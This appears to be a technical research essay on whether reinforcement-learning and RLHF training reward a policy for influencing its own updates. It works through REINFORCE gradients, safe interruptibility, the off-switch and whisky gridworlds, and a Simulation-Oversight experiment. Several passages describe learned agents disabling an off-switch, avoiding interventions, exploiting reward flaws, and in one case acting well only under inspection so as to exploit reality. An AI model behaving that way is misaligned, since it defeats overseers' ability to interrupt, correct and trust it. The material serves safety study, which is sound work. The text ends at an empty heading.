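# Do policy-gradient and RLHF-style training reward a model for shaping its own updates?

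## Policy gradients and what it means to influence one's own update

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that well-rewarded actions become more frequent. Engineers use this method to train robots and game-playing systems, and to refine language models after their initial training on text. The training examples come from the program's own behaviour, rather than from a fixed dataset as in supervised learning, so what the program does now affects how the algorithm will change it.

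Suppose a delivery robot makes one trip a day, and a learning algorithm adjusts it overnight. The old route earns 3 points. A new route earns only 1, because the robot handles that route's junctions badly. But a day on the new route gives the algorithm data about junctions, and after one night's adjustment the new route earns 7. Choosing it on the first day loses 2 points, but the next trip on it earns 4 more than the old route would. Would training ever make the robot more likely to choose the new route because of how that choice affects the adjustment?

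The overnight change is the robot's *own update*, meaning a change that a learning algorithm makes to a policy using data the policy generated. Whether ordinary training methods reward a policy for shaping such updates depends on which quantities their formulas multiply together.

### The REINFORCE update

A *policy* is the thing that training changes. For each situation, or *state*, it assigns a probability to every available action, and the system acts by sampling from those probabilities. An *episode* is one run of interaction from a start state to an end, such as one delivery, one game of chess, or one response from a chatbot. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode:

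$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The *discount* γ, which ranges from 0 to 1, shrinks later rewards. Only the immediate reward counts at γ = 0, while all rewards in the episode count equally at γ = 1. The usual setting for language models is γ = 1, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The sum is called a *Monte Carlo return* when it includes only rewards that were actually received, with no estimates of the rest.

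Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters, written θ, in the direction that raises expected return. The simplest of them is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. After an episode ends, the algorithm goes back over each action and applies

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here π is the policy, *a* the action, *s* the state and α a small step size. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. The return scales the step in that direction, and a negative return reverses it.

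Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, works through a policy-gradient update for a four-legged robot on a track with gaps. The robot reads a distance sensor *x* and either walks or jumps. Its probability of jumping is σ(*wx* + *b*), where σ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the two parameters start at *w* = 1 and *b* = −2. At a reading of 3, the probability of jumping is 0.731. If the robot jumps and the return is +1, the gradient is (1 − 0.731) × 3 = 0.807 for *w* and 0.269 for *b*. With a step size of 0.1, *w* rises to 1.081 and *b* to −1.973, and the probability of jumping at that reading rises to about 0.78. If the robot had walked instead and received −1, the probability of jumping would have risen further, to 0.849, because walking was the less likely action and the gradient is larger for unlikely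 actions.

Raw returns vary a lot from one episode to the next, so practitioners usually subtract a *baseline*, a reference value for the state, and multiply by the difference. This reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction. Because the action probabilities always sum to one, any quantity that is the same whichever action the policy picks cancels out in expectation. The baseline is often a *critic*, a learned estimate of future return. Actions whose returns exceed the critic's estimate become more likely, and those whose returns fall below it become less likely. Some algorithms also *bootstrap*, using the critic's estimate in place of rewards they have not observed. That matters for the delivery robot because the estimate might in principle carry information that the observed rewards of one trip lack.

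*On-policy* learning uses data from the policy that the algorithm is currently improving. *Off-policy* learning uses data from some other policy, often an earlier version of the same one. The system may keep this data in a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience for repeated use. The distinction is less sharp in practice. Lambert reports that policy-gradient training of language models commonly takes one to four gradient steps on each batch of data, and after the first step the data are already slightly out of date. The usual correction is an *importance ratio*, the current policy's probability of an action divided by the earlier policy's probability of the same action.

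*Function approximation* means representing a policy or critic with parameters shared across states, typically in a neural network, instead of a table with a separate entry for each state. An update at one state can therefore change behavior at others. In Santana's robot, which has only two parameters, the successful jump at a reading of 3 also raises the probability of jumping at a reading of 1 from 0.269 to about 0.29, although nothing happened at that reading.

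Three training methods built from these parts recur in the debate. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient algorithm that normally uses a learned critic and limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a *reward model* to people's preferences between responses, then trains a language model to score well on it, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Outcome-reward training gives each finished response a single score, based for example on whether its answer to a math problem is correct. It often compares each response with others to the same prompt instead of using a critic.

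### Affecting an update and earning reward for it

In a simple REINFORCE version of the delivery robot's choice, a single parameter controls the route, the two routes are equally likely at first, the step size is 0.1, and the baseline is the average return of 2. The new route's return is 1 point below the baseline, and the old route's is 1 point above it. Whichever route the robot takes, the update lowers the probability of the new route from 0.5 to about 0.488, which discourages the choice that would have improved later trips.

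The same trip also produces updates for the turns the robot made at each junction, and those updates make the new route worth 7. So a single night's adjustment makes the robot better at the new route but less likely to take it. If the robot chooses the new route again, the 7 points count in favour of that second choice, not the first.

The robot may still end up taking the new route. Sampling may send it that way often enough for the skill to build up, and ordinary reinforcement then favours the new route because it yields more reward. An observer who saw only the final behaviour could easily conclude that training had rewarded the robot for practising early on, when it had actually rewarded taking the new route once the robot was good at it.

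Now suppose the algorithm instead weights the first day's choice by that day's points plus the next day's. If the routes are still close to equally likely on the second day, choosing the new route first leads to a total of about 6 points, and choosing the old one first leads to about 5. The new route therefore becomes more likely from the first day. This change adds a *cross-update term* to the gradient, which credits an action for reward earned after the update it influenced.

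Researchers have built algorithms with such a term on purpose. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, were working on meta-learning, where the aim is a starting policy that adapts to an unfamiliar task after very little experience. The standard objective in that field already measures the return *after* adaptation. They pointed out that optimising it in the usual way still ignores how the early policy's choices determine the data behind the adaptation. Their algorithm, E-MAML, adds the missing piece:

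$$R(\tau) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\bar\tau)$$

where τ̄ is the experience before the update, τ the experience after it and *R*(τ) the later return. The early actions get credit for the later return, and this term gives them none for their own. On a grid world with rules that changed from task to task, E-MAML reached about the same final performance as the version without the term (MAML) but got there faster. Stadie and colleagues had expected the term to work by encouraging exploration and left open whether it does, so the result is modest evidence about the size of the effect. It is better evidence on the structural point, since nobody would need to add the term if the usual derivation supplied it. *MAME* (2019), a later paper on the same problem, credits E-MAML as the first attempt to assign credit in this way.

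Every policy that generates its own training data therefore affects its own updates, including one that acts at random. The effect can be large even when the policy gets no credit for it. In some versions of RLHF, developers periodically retrain the reward model on the current policy's responses, so the policy influences the reward model that will later score it. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, derived the full gradient for an idealised form of this arrangement and showed that REINFORCE and PPO, as normally applied, leave out the part that reflects this influence.

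Whether a model intends to affect its updates is a separate question, which depends on the goals and plans it has after training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, describes a model that training rewards for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The model could still acquire the goal of maximising gold coins over all time, and could do well in training with that goal, even though nothing after the ten-minute mark affected the gradients. It might then try to steer its updates without having been rewarded for steering. A model can also be rewarded for shaping its update without intending to, as the delivery robot is under the modified rule above. The robot has only a probability attached to a route and no representation of training.

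### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for the middle case, which concerns reward. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would increase performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that, given enough capacity and experience, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. A learner *pursues* an incentive if it performs the behaviour.

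If performance means points over many days, the delivery robot has an incentive to practise on the new route from the start. Plain REINFORCE with one-day episodes hides this incentive, and the two-day rule reveals it. Even under the two-day rule, the robot might not pursue the incentive, for instance because its sensors cannot tell the junctions apart, so practising teaches it nothing.

The definitions make the question harder to settle by watching a trained system. A learner may ignore a revealed incentive because the task is too difficult or the training too short. It may also perform the behaviour incidentally while the incentive stays hidden, as Krueger and colleagues note when they distinguish hiding an incentive from prohibiting a behaviour. They therefore built environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its algorithm revealed. We have no such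 guarantee for large neural networks, so much of the argument has to rely on the update rules themselves.

### Three views

On one view, training optimises only within the episode. A commenter on Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) wrote that most algorithms in use converge, at least roughly, to maximising reward per episode, and that in most cases the training process clearly does not optimise across episodes. Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) gives a mechanism for supervised learning, in which an answer to one question may make a later question easier, but the gain on the later question reinforces whatever exploited the easier question and does not specially favour whatever made it easier.

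A second view is that on-policy learning accounts for changes to the policy's own behaviour, because it trains on what the policy actually does after a change. The closest formal test is *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021), which studies settings where something alters an action before it takes effect. Some algorithms learned to avoid harmful alterations and others ignored them, but whether an algorithm was on-policy did not predict which it would do. One on-policy method converged to the same behaviour as a standard off-policy one.

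According to the third view, selection across updates rewards self-influence. A process that keeps or discards whole learners based on their results after several updates will favour those whose earlier behaviour set up good later results, whatever the inner algorithm does. Krueger and colleagues found this in a small game where cooperating slightly lowers reward now but raises it on the next step. REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero learned not to cooperate, but adding an outer loop that selected among many copies of the learner often led to cooperation.

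The first and third views can both be true of the same training run, since the first concerns each gradient step and the third concerns whatever process selects among the results. The first and second views conflict on REINFORCE and PPO, which are both on-policy and episodic.

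## Tabular results on learning when actions are modified

The on-policy view grew out of research on how to interrupt a robot during training without teaching it to avoid interruptions. Most of the proofs concern *tabular* learners, which keep a separate number for every combination of state and action. Researchers can work out which behaviour such a learner settles on, which depends on the later action the algorithm uses to evaluate an earlier one.

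### Interruptions as changes to behaviour

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry one in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so the trip earns nothing. The outdoor trip is therefore worth 0.5 on average. A learner that counts the shutdowns as part of the task will stay indoors and sort, even though the designers set a higher reward for carrying because it matters more.

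Orseau and Armstrong proposed treating an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy, and not as an event in the world. The behaviour that results is a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{followed}}(a \mid s) = \theta I(s)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta I(s)\big)\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here π is the robot's own policy and π with the superscript INT is the interruption policy, such as "stop moving". *I*(*s*) is the chance that a state calls for an interruption. θ scales that chance down, because a robot that people always stop at the same spot never learns what lies beyond it. θ may rise towards 1 as training goes on. The robot is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, its own policy still becomes optimal for the task without them.

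A two-state example from the paper shows how a learner can fail this test. In the starting state, action *b* gives a reward of 0.9 and leads back to the start, while action *a* gives 1 and leads to a second state. There, *a* gives 1 again, but an interruption can force *b*, which gives 0. With a discount of 0.5 and no interruptions, always choosing *a* is worth 2 and always choosing *b* is worth 1.8. If interruptions occur at least half the time in the second state, choosing *a* is worth less than 1.8. A learner that accounts for interruptions therefore chooses *b* and never enters the second state, where it could be interrupted.

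Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, come out differently here. Both keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimate the return that follows action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the entry for the latest action towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning is off-policy because it uses the highest action value at the next state *s*′, whatever the robot does there. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes. If an interruption forces a bad action at *s*′, Sarsa, unlike Q-learning, passes that action's low value back to the previous step.

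Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in finite environments where every state stays reachable, and that Sarsa is not. Their simple repair, *Safe Sarsa*, draws the next action in the update target from the robot's own policy, even while the interruption policy is in control. They proved nothing about policy gradients, and cited Williams's 1992 paper on REINFORCE as an example of methods that might have no easy repair.

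### The off-switch and the whisky

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) studied the question in neural networks. Their test environments are small grids in which the agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

In the off-switch grid, the direct route to the goal passes through a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing the robot for the rest of the episode. A button disables the freezing, but reaching it requires a detour. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses these grids, reports that the direct route takes 8 steps and returns 42 if uninterrupted, while the detour takes 12 steps and returns 38. A frozen robot finishes with about −100, so the direct route averages about −29. A learner that takes the interruptions into account therefore does much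 better by pressing the button, although the designers would prefer that it didn't.

In the whisky grid, a flask on the direct path to the gold gives a reward of 5, but a robot that drinks it then moves at random most of the time. Walking round the flask takes 6 steps and returns 44, while the path through it typically fails and returns about 1. Here the designers do want the robot to account for how drinking would change its later behaviour.

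Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning systems. A2C is an on-policy policy-gradient method with a critic. Rainbow is an elaborate, off-policy neural-network version of Q-learning that trains from a replay buffer. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not. The researchers left A2C out of the whisky comparison because the whisky raises the rate of random exploratory moves, and A2C does not explore that way. They compared standard Rainbow with a version that uses Sarsa's target. Standard Rainbow drank the whisky, while the Sarsa version went round it.

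They attributed this to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Off-policy algorithms learn which policy would be best if the robot could follow it, so they value the state after the whisky as though the robot could still walk straight to the gold. On-policy algorithms learn the value of what the robot does, including its stumbling.

This fits all four results, but two details of the experiments suggest something more specific. Rainbow ignored the off-switch only after a small change to its code, which made it record "up" as the action when the robot tried to go left but the interruption pushed it up. Otherwise, the loss from freezing would have lowered the table-like values for "left". Leike and colleagues also had to restrict Rainbow to targets with a single observed reward. With three observed rewards in each target, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, even though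 it still learned from a replay buffer.

The only evidence on policy gradients is A2C's result in the off-switch environment, and A2C differs from Rainbow in much more than being on-policy. The paper lists policy gradients among the methods that are not safely interruptible, but it cites Orseau and Armstrong, who prove this only for Sarsa.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) have since tested language models on the same grids in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. Four models nearly solved the whisky grid with no training on it. Results on the off-switch grid were mixed. The model with the best safety score, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, treated the interruption tile as an item to collect and walked into it. They also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but on other grids, so the whisky and off-switch scores reflect what the models could already do and do not show which behaviour an update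 rule would reward.

### Separating the policy from the action that takes effect

Langlois and Everitt gave the problem a general form. A *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It assumes that whatever action the policy picks takes effect. Their *modified-action MDP* (MAMDP) drops that assumption and adds an action-selection function:

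$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

This function gives the probability that action *a* takes effect in state *s* when the policy is π. The *intended action* is the one sampled from the policy, and the *executed action* is the one that takes effect. If nothing interferes, the function equals π(*a* | *s*). Orseau and Armstrong's mixture of two policies is another special case.

The function takes the whole policy as input, not only its action probabilities in the current state. A supervisor can therefore block an action in one state because of what the policy would do in another or, if the policy is a neural network, because of its activations.

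A learner might work around such modifications in two ways. A *state incentive* is a reward for steering towards states where modifications are rarer or more favourable, as the robot does when it presses the button. A *policy incentive* is a reward for changing the policy itself so that the current modification does less harm. For example, training might shape a network to look harmless to an inspector. To tell which incentives an objective creates, Langlois and Everitt drew causal diagrams and traced how the policy and the modification jointly influence reward. There can be a policy incentive if their influences first meet at the executed action, before the policy has affected any state, and a state incentive if they meet only after the policy has affected a state.

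They compared four objectives, all of which have the same solutions when the executed action is always the intended one.

*Reward maximisation* looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Evolution strategies do this by testing variations of a whole policy, measuring the total reward of each, and moving towards the better ones. This search uses no information about why one policy scores higher than another, so any way a policy can increase reward counts, and reward maximisation therefore has both incentives.

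*Bellman optimality* is the objective behind Q-learning. It asks for values that satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'} \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and for a policy that picks the highest-valued action in each state. *P*<sub>A</sub> appears nowhere in the equation. The solution is therefore the optimal policy for a world without modifications, however often they occur in training, and neither incentive exists.

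The remaining objectives generalise Sarsa, which evaluates a policy by looking at the action that comes next:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_{a'}\, Q_\pi(s',a')$$

When intended and executed actions can differ, *a*′ must be defined as one or the other. The *virtual policy value* objective samples *a*′ from the policy π, as Safe Sarsa does, so *P*<sub>A</sub> drops out again. A policy that always picks the best action according to its own values is optimal in an ordinary MDP, so the solution is the same as for Q-learning, with neither incentive.

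The *empirical policy value* objective samples *a*′ from *P*<sub>A</sub>, the distribution of actions that actually take effect. Its values therefore correctly account for later modifications, which creates a state incentive. But the policy still picks the action with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*), which is calculated as if the chosen action will take effect now, so there is no policy incentive.

This last objective sometimes has no solution. In Langlois and Everitt's example, a single decision offers three actions. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same decision, with a discount of 0.9. An override replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy picks action 3 with certainty. If the policy is less than certain, action 3 has the highest value, so the policy should pick it with certainty. But then the override applies and the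 value of action 3 falls to −0.8, so no policy is best by its own values.

Langlois and Everitt also proved that Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa converge to the solutions of their objectives. The proof requires a table of values, so it does not cover neural networks. Step sizes must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. A solution must also exist, which is guaranteed for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa but not for Empirical Sarsa. Finally, every state-action pair must occur infinitely often as an *executed* action. Ordinary random exploration cannot guarantee this, because a supervisor who always blocks an action prevents the learner from seeing its result.

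### The Simulation-Oversight experiment

Langlois and Everitt built a small three-state environment to distinguish the four objectives. In Choice, the agent picks whether to do a task in a simulation (Sim) or in reality (Real), and one time in ten it ends up in the other. It can then Complete the task or Exploit a flaw in the reward function. In Sim, Complete earns a reward of 0 and Exploit earns 1. In Real, the rewards are 2 and 3. The agent can also Abort in any state, which earns −3 and ends the episode.

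Whenever the agent enters Real, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in Sim. If the simulated action is Exploit, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with Abort.

Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm in 100 runs of ten million steps. For each algorithm, all 100 runs reached the same policy. The mean returns below follow from the rewards and the one-in-ten chance of ending up in the other state.

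| Algorithm | Choice | Sim | Real | Mean return | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | neither |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | neither |
| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 | state |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 | state and policy |

Q-learning does badly because it records the −3 penalty in the table entry for Abort, the action executed when the supervisor steps in. The entry for Exploit in Real changes only when Exploit is executed. This happens occasionally, because the agent explores at random and sometimes does something other than Exploit in the simulated check. Exploit then gives a reward of 3. The table therefore ranks Exploit as the best action in Real, and Real as the better choice at the start, even though the agent loses 3 points in most episodes. Virtual Sarsa makes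 the same mistake because it looks up the value of the intended next action, which is nearly always Exploit.

Empirical Sarsa updates using the value of the next action that was executed. After the agent enters Real, that action is usually Abort, so the updates move the value of choosing Real toward about −3, and the agent goes to Sim instead. It does not learn that behaving well in Sim would stop the interventions in Real. The entry for Exploit in Sim includes only the reward that follows in the same episode, which is 1, compared with 0 for Complete.

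Evolution strategies compare whole policies by their total reward. A policy that completes the task in Sim gives up 1 point in the one episode in ten that ends up there, and in exchange it can exploit the flaw in Real without being stopped. This policy scores higher than the honest policy of completing the task everywhere, which averages 1.8, but the search needed orders of magnitude more training data to find the exploiting policy. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well under inspection so that it can misbehave where more is at stake. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because their failures make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

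### Why the on-policy explanation failed

Virtual Sarsa, an on-policy method, learned the same policy as Q-learning, which is off-policy. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but their policies differed from Virtual Sarsa's and from each other's. Safe Sarsa was already a counterexample in 2016, a year before Leike and colleagues proposed the explanation.

A defender of the old hypothesis could reply that "on-policy" becomes ambiguous once the intended and executed actions differ. Virtual Sarsa evaluates the intended policy, and Empirical Sarsa evaluates the executed one. If "on-policy" means evaluating executed behaviour, the hypothesis correctly predicts which of these algorithms have a state incentive. It still doesn't cover policy incentives, which evolution strategies have and Empirical Sarsa lacks. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE only on a separate one-step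 problem, where it behaved unlike the other four algorithms, and they left its classification to future work.

The original observations held up on slightly altered versions of the two grids. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off-switch alone but drank the whisky, because they did not account for modifications. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did account for them, so they disabled the off-switch and avoided the whisky. Each algorithm therefore got one grid right and the other wrong by the designers' standards.

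An experimenter can change this by having the program record the drunk robot's *intended* move. The stumbling then becomes part of how the world responds to that move, and Q-learning will learn to avoid the whisky. This is the reverse of the code change that made Rainbow ignore the off-switch. Recording the intended move works only if the modification depends on nothing about the policy except its action probabilities in the current state. The supervisor in Simulation-Oversight checks what the policy would do in a different state, so the change would not work there.

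A recent robotics example shows how much it matters how training code handles an interruption. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) examines training in which an expert can trigger an emergency stop. When the code treated a stop as the true end of the episode, the policy lost all the reward that could have come later. That loss was enough to teach it to avoid interventions, even though they carried no penalty, and its success rate collapsed.

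### Writing an own update as an action modification

The delivery robot from the opening section changes its behaviour overnight, as the whisky changes the robot's behaviour in the grid. This suggests a translation. Let *D* be the data from the first day and *U*(π, *D*) the policy that the learning algorithm produces from the old policy and those data. The update then looks like an action-selection function:

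$$P_A\big(a \mid \pi, (s, D)\big) = U(\pi, D)(a \mid s)$$

On the first day, *D* is empty and the robot follows π. On the second day, it reaches the same junctions and π is still its reference point, but the turns it executes come from the updated policy.

The state has to include the data. Otherwise the same π would give different turns at the same junction depending on what happened the day before, and *P*<sub>A</sub> would not be a function of policy and state. Langlois and Everitt did this in both grids. In their whisky grid, "drunk" and "sober" are different states even in the same cell. In the off-switch grid, they added a cell that the robot enters when an interruption begins, so that its position shows whether it is frozen. The delivery robot needs only one extra bit, which records whether it took the new route yesterday.

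The two incentives can now be applied to a model's own updates. A state incentive would reward taking the new route on day one to reach the "practised" state, where the turns will be better. A policy incentive would reward starting parameters that one night of training can improve a great deal.

If an episode covers both days, practising first earns 1 + 7 = 8 points, and taking the old route twice earns 6. Reward maximisation therefore favours practice. So does the empirical policy value, because it is calculated from the turns the robot actually makes on day two. Bellman values are calculated using the best available turns on both days, whether or not the robot has practised. Bellman optimality might still favour the new route if good driving there earns 7 points, but the "practised" bit adds nothing to the route's value. This analysis requires both days to count towards one return, so it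 doesn't apply to one-day episodes.

The translation fails at the update. Whisky interferes between the policy and the robot's movements, so the intended action can differ from the executed one, but a learning update changes the policy itself. The next morning, the robot samples a turn from its new parameters and makes that turn, so the intended and executed actions are the same. According to an Alignment Forum summary of Langlois and Everitt, corrected with Langlois's comments, the modifications in their model affect particular actions and not the policy itself.

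As a result, Virtual and Empirical Sarsa would not differ here, because both would look up the same action from the updated policy. To make them differ, a programmer would have to store a copy of the first day's policy and treat its choices as the intended ones, which ordinary Sarsa does not do.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extended the modified-action model to drones whose policies have memory, letting *P*<sub>A</sub> depend on the whole history of observations and actions. In simulations, a temporary override altered the contents of the memory, and the risk of collision stayed higher after the policy regained control. The override changed how the policy acted later, as the policy's own updates do, but it did not change the parameters.

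The convergence proof also has a problem when the modification comes from the learner's own updates. It treats *P*<sub>A</sub> as a fixed feature of the environment while the learning algorithm adjusts π, but in the translation, *U* is itself a step of that algorithm. If *U* uses the same step sizes as the rest of training, the proof requires them to shrink towards zero. The overnight change in the robot's driving then shrinks too, so the theorem describes a learner whose updates have become too small to be worth influencing.

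## The view that training optimises only within an episode

Langlois and Everitt's proofs hold the modification fixed while the policy learns, so they leave open how REINFORCE treats its own updates. We can find out by calculating the gradient that would maximise reward over two episodes, with one update between them, and checking which parts of it REINFORCE computes.

### The full gradient over two episodes

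Let θ be the policy's parameters in the first episode, τ₁ the record of that episode and *R*₁ its return. The learning rule *U* produces new parameters θ′ = *U*(θ, τ₁). The policy then runs a second episode, τ₂, with return *R*₂. The gradient of the expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{R_1 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_1)}_{\text{same-episode}} + \underbrace{R_2 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_1)}_{\text{cross-update}} + \underbrace{R_2 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta'}(\tau_2)}_{\text{pass-back}}\Big]$$

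where π(τ) is the probability of the actions in τ. The formula comes from multiplying each of the two returns by the gradient of each episode's log-probability. That gives four products, but the one that pairs *R*₁ with the second episode's actions averages to zero, because *R*₁ is already settled when those actions happen.

The same-episode term credits the first episode's actions with that episode's reward, and the cross-update term credits them with the second episode's reward. The pass-back term measures how a small change in the original parameters would have changed the updated parameters and thereby the second episode's actions.

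REINFORCE computes the same-episode term after the first episode and applies it. After the second episode it computes the same kind of term again, at the new parameters:

$$R_2 \nabla_{\theta'} \log \pi_{\theta'}(\tau_2)$$

This expression is most of the pass-back term, which by the chain rule equals the expression multiplied by the derivative of θ′ with respect to θ. When *U* is REINFORCE, that derivative is the identity matrix plus a correction proportional to the step size α. So REINFORCE misses the correction and the entire cross-update term.

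Suppose a policy chooses between two actions in the first episode. Action *x* earns a reward of 1 now and nothing in the next episode. Action *y* earns nothing now, but training on its data teaches the policy a skill that earns 3 in the next episode. A single parameter θ sets the probability of *x*, which starts at 0.5. The skill uses separate parameters, and the second episode offers no choice between *x* and *y*.

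| First action | Probability | Gradient of log-probability | Reward now | Reward next episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| *y* | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 3 |

The same-episode term is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = +0.25, which favours *x*. The cross-update term is 0.5 × 3 × (−0.5) = −0.75, which favours *y*. The pass-back term is zero because θ plays no part in the second episode. The full gradient is therefore −0.5, but REINFORCE follows only the same-episode term, +0.25. The average total starts at 2 points. Always choosing *y* would raise it to 3, but REINFORCE moves the policy towards *x*, which lowers it to 1.

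The single update in the example has a large effect, worth 3 points. If the update is the only link between the two episodes, both missing pieces shrink with α, because an update of size zero would not change the second return. With very small steps, REINFORCE leaves out very little at each update, though the omissions could add up over a long run.

### What it takes to put the missing term back

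REINFORCE as it stands can hardly include the cross-update term, because it updates the policy before the second reward exists. Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017) solved this problem in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*. Their algorithm runs one task with the original parameters, makes a trial update, runs the next task with the updated parameters, and then adjusts the original parameters. Its gradient includes both the cross-update term and the pass-back term. They used it to train simulated robots to wrestle opponents that changed between rounds.

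Rehearsal requires playing each task twice, which they noted is often impossible once a system is in use. They also found that optimising through a continuing chain of updates was unstable and often diverged, so they started every rehearsal from the same parameters and limited it to one change of task.

MAML, the meta-learning method that Stadie and colleagues extended, also simulates an update during training, but it treats the first update as deterministic. It therefore keeps the pass-back term but drops the cross-update term.

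The labels in this literature can mislead. In *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020) extended the formula to longer chains of updates and to several learners at once. They describe their "current policy" term as the standard policy gradient, but it is the cross-update term, because its return comes from after the update. Their "own learning" term is the pass-back term. They also added a term for the policy's influence on how *other* agents learn. In a simple zero-sum game, training without this added term made the agent's performance steadily worse.

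*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) presents a policy gradient that accounts for the other agents' learning without needing higher-order derivatives. Here too, researchers had to work out how to credit an agent for shaping another's learning and build that into the algorithm.

### The argument from persistence

An objection to this view is that the gradient may be the wrong place to look. The policy left at the end of a long training run must have survived every update, so we might expect it to be one whose actions helped it survive.

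Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended the within-episode view in the comments on Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. Another commenter, Ofer, had proposed a learning algorithm that randomises all of a model's parameters after any episode in which the model fails to achieve its goal, and otherwise leaves the model unchanged. Ofer argued that this algorithm should eventually produce a model that succeeds in every later episode, if such a model exists.

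Christiano agreed that any policy that lasts under this algorithm must take actions that lead to success in future episodes. But he didn't count the algorithm as episodic, because in effect it optimises total performance regardless of episode boundaries. Dai found it hard to see that the algorithm wasn't episodic, since it takes only the current episode into account when choosing actions. He asked how anyone could recognise an episodic algorithm without running it.

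Christiano had no mechanical test, but he suggested asking whether the training process is more likely to produce a policy that has the property. Ofer's algorithm is more likely to produce a policy whose actions pay off in later episodes. Christiano saw no obvious mechanism for this in normal reinforcement learning, though he added that it isn't obvious that none exists until someone proves that the algorithm converges to optimising per-episode reward. When Dai asked whether such proofs exist, Christiano replied that most algorithms in use are known to converge or roughly converge in this way, but he did not cite any proofs.

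A small example shows the difference in mechanism. Suppose the delivery robot can choose whether to charge its battery at the end of each day, and a day's deliveries succeed only if it charged the evening before. Under Ofer's algorithm, a robot that never charges soon fails and loses all its parameters, including the ones that made it skip charging, while a robot that always charges keeps its parameters forever.

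Suppose the robot is trained with REINFORCE on one-day episodes, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, and currently skips charging 90% of the time. After a failed day, the update makes that day's choice less likely, although the previous day's choice caused the failure. On average, these updates don't make the robot more likely to charge, even though it skips on most failed days. It skips nine times as often as it charges, but the gradient is nine times as large when it charges, because charging is the unlikely action. The two effects cancel exactly.

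A policy can persist under REINFORCE for reasons unrelated to later reward. A robot that always charges, or always skips, never tries the alternative, so its updates are zero and its policy doesn't change. Ofer agreed in the thread that the argument doesn't apply to gradient descent, and later withdrew it for common practical algorithms in general.

The persistence idea still appears in discussions of what AI systems will want. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from the expectation that AIs will have motivations that lead to behaviour that gets those motivations selected. This is reasonable as a general principle, but what it predicts depends on what "selected" means in a given training process. In REINFORCE, it means being reinforced according to reward from the same episode.

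### Which episode training rewards

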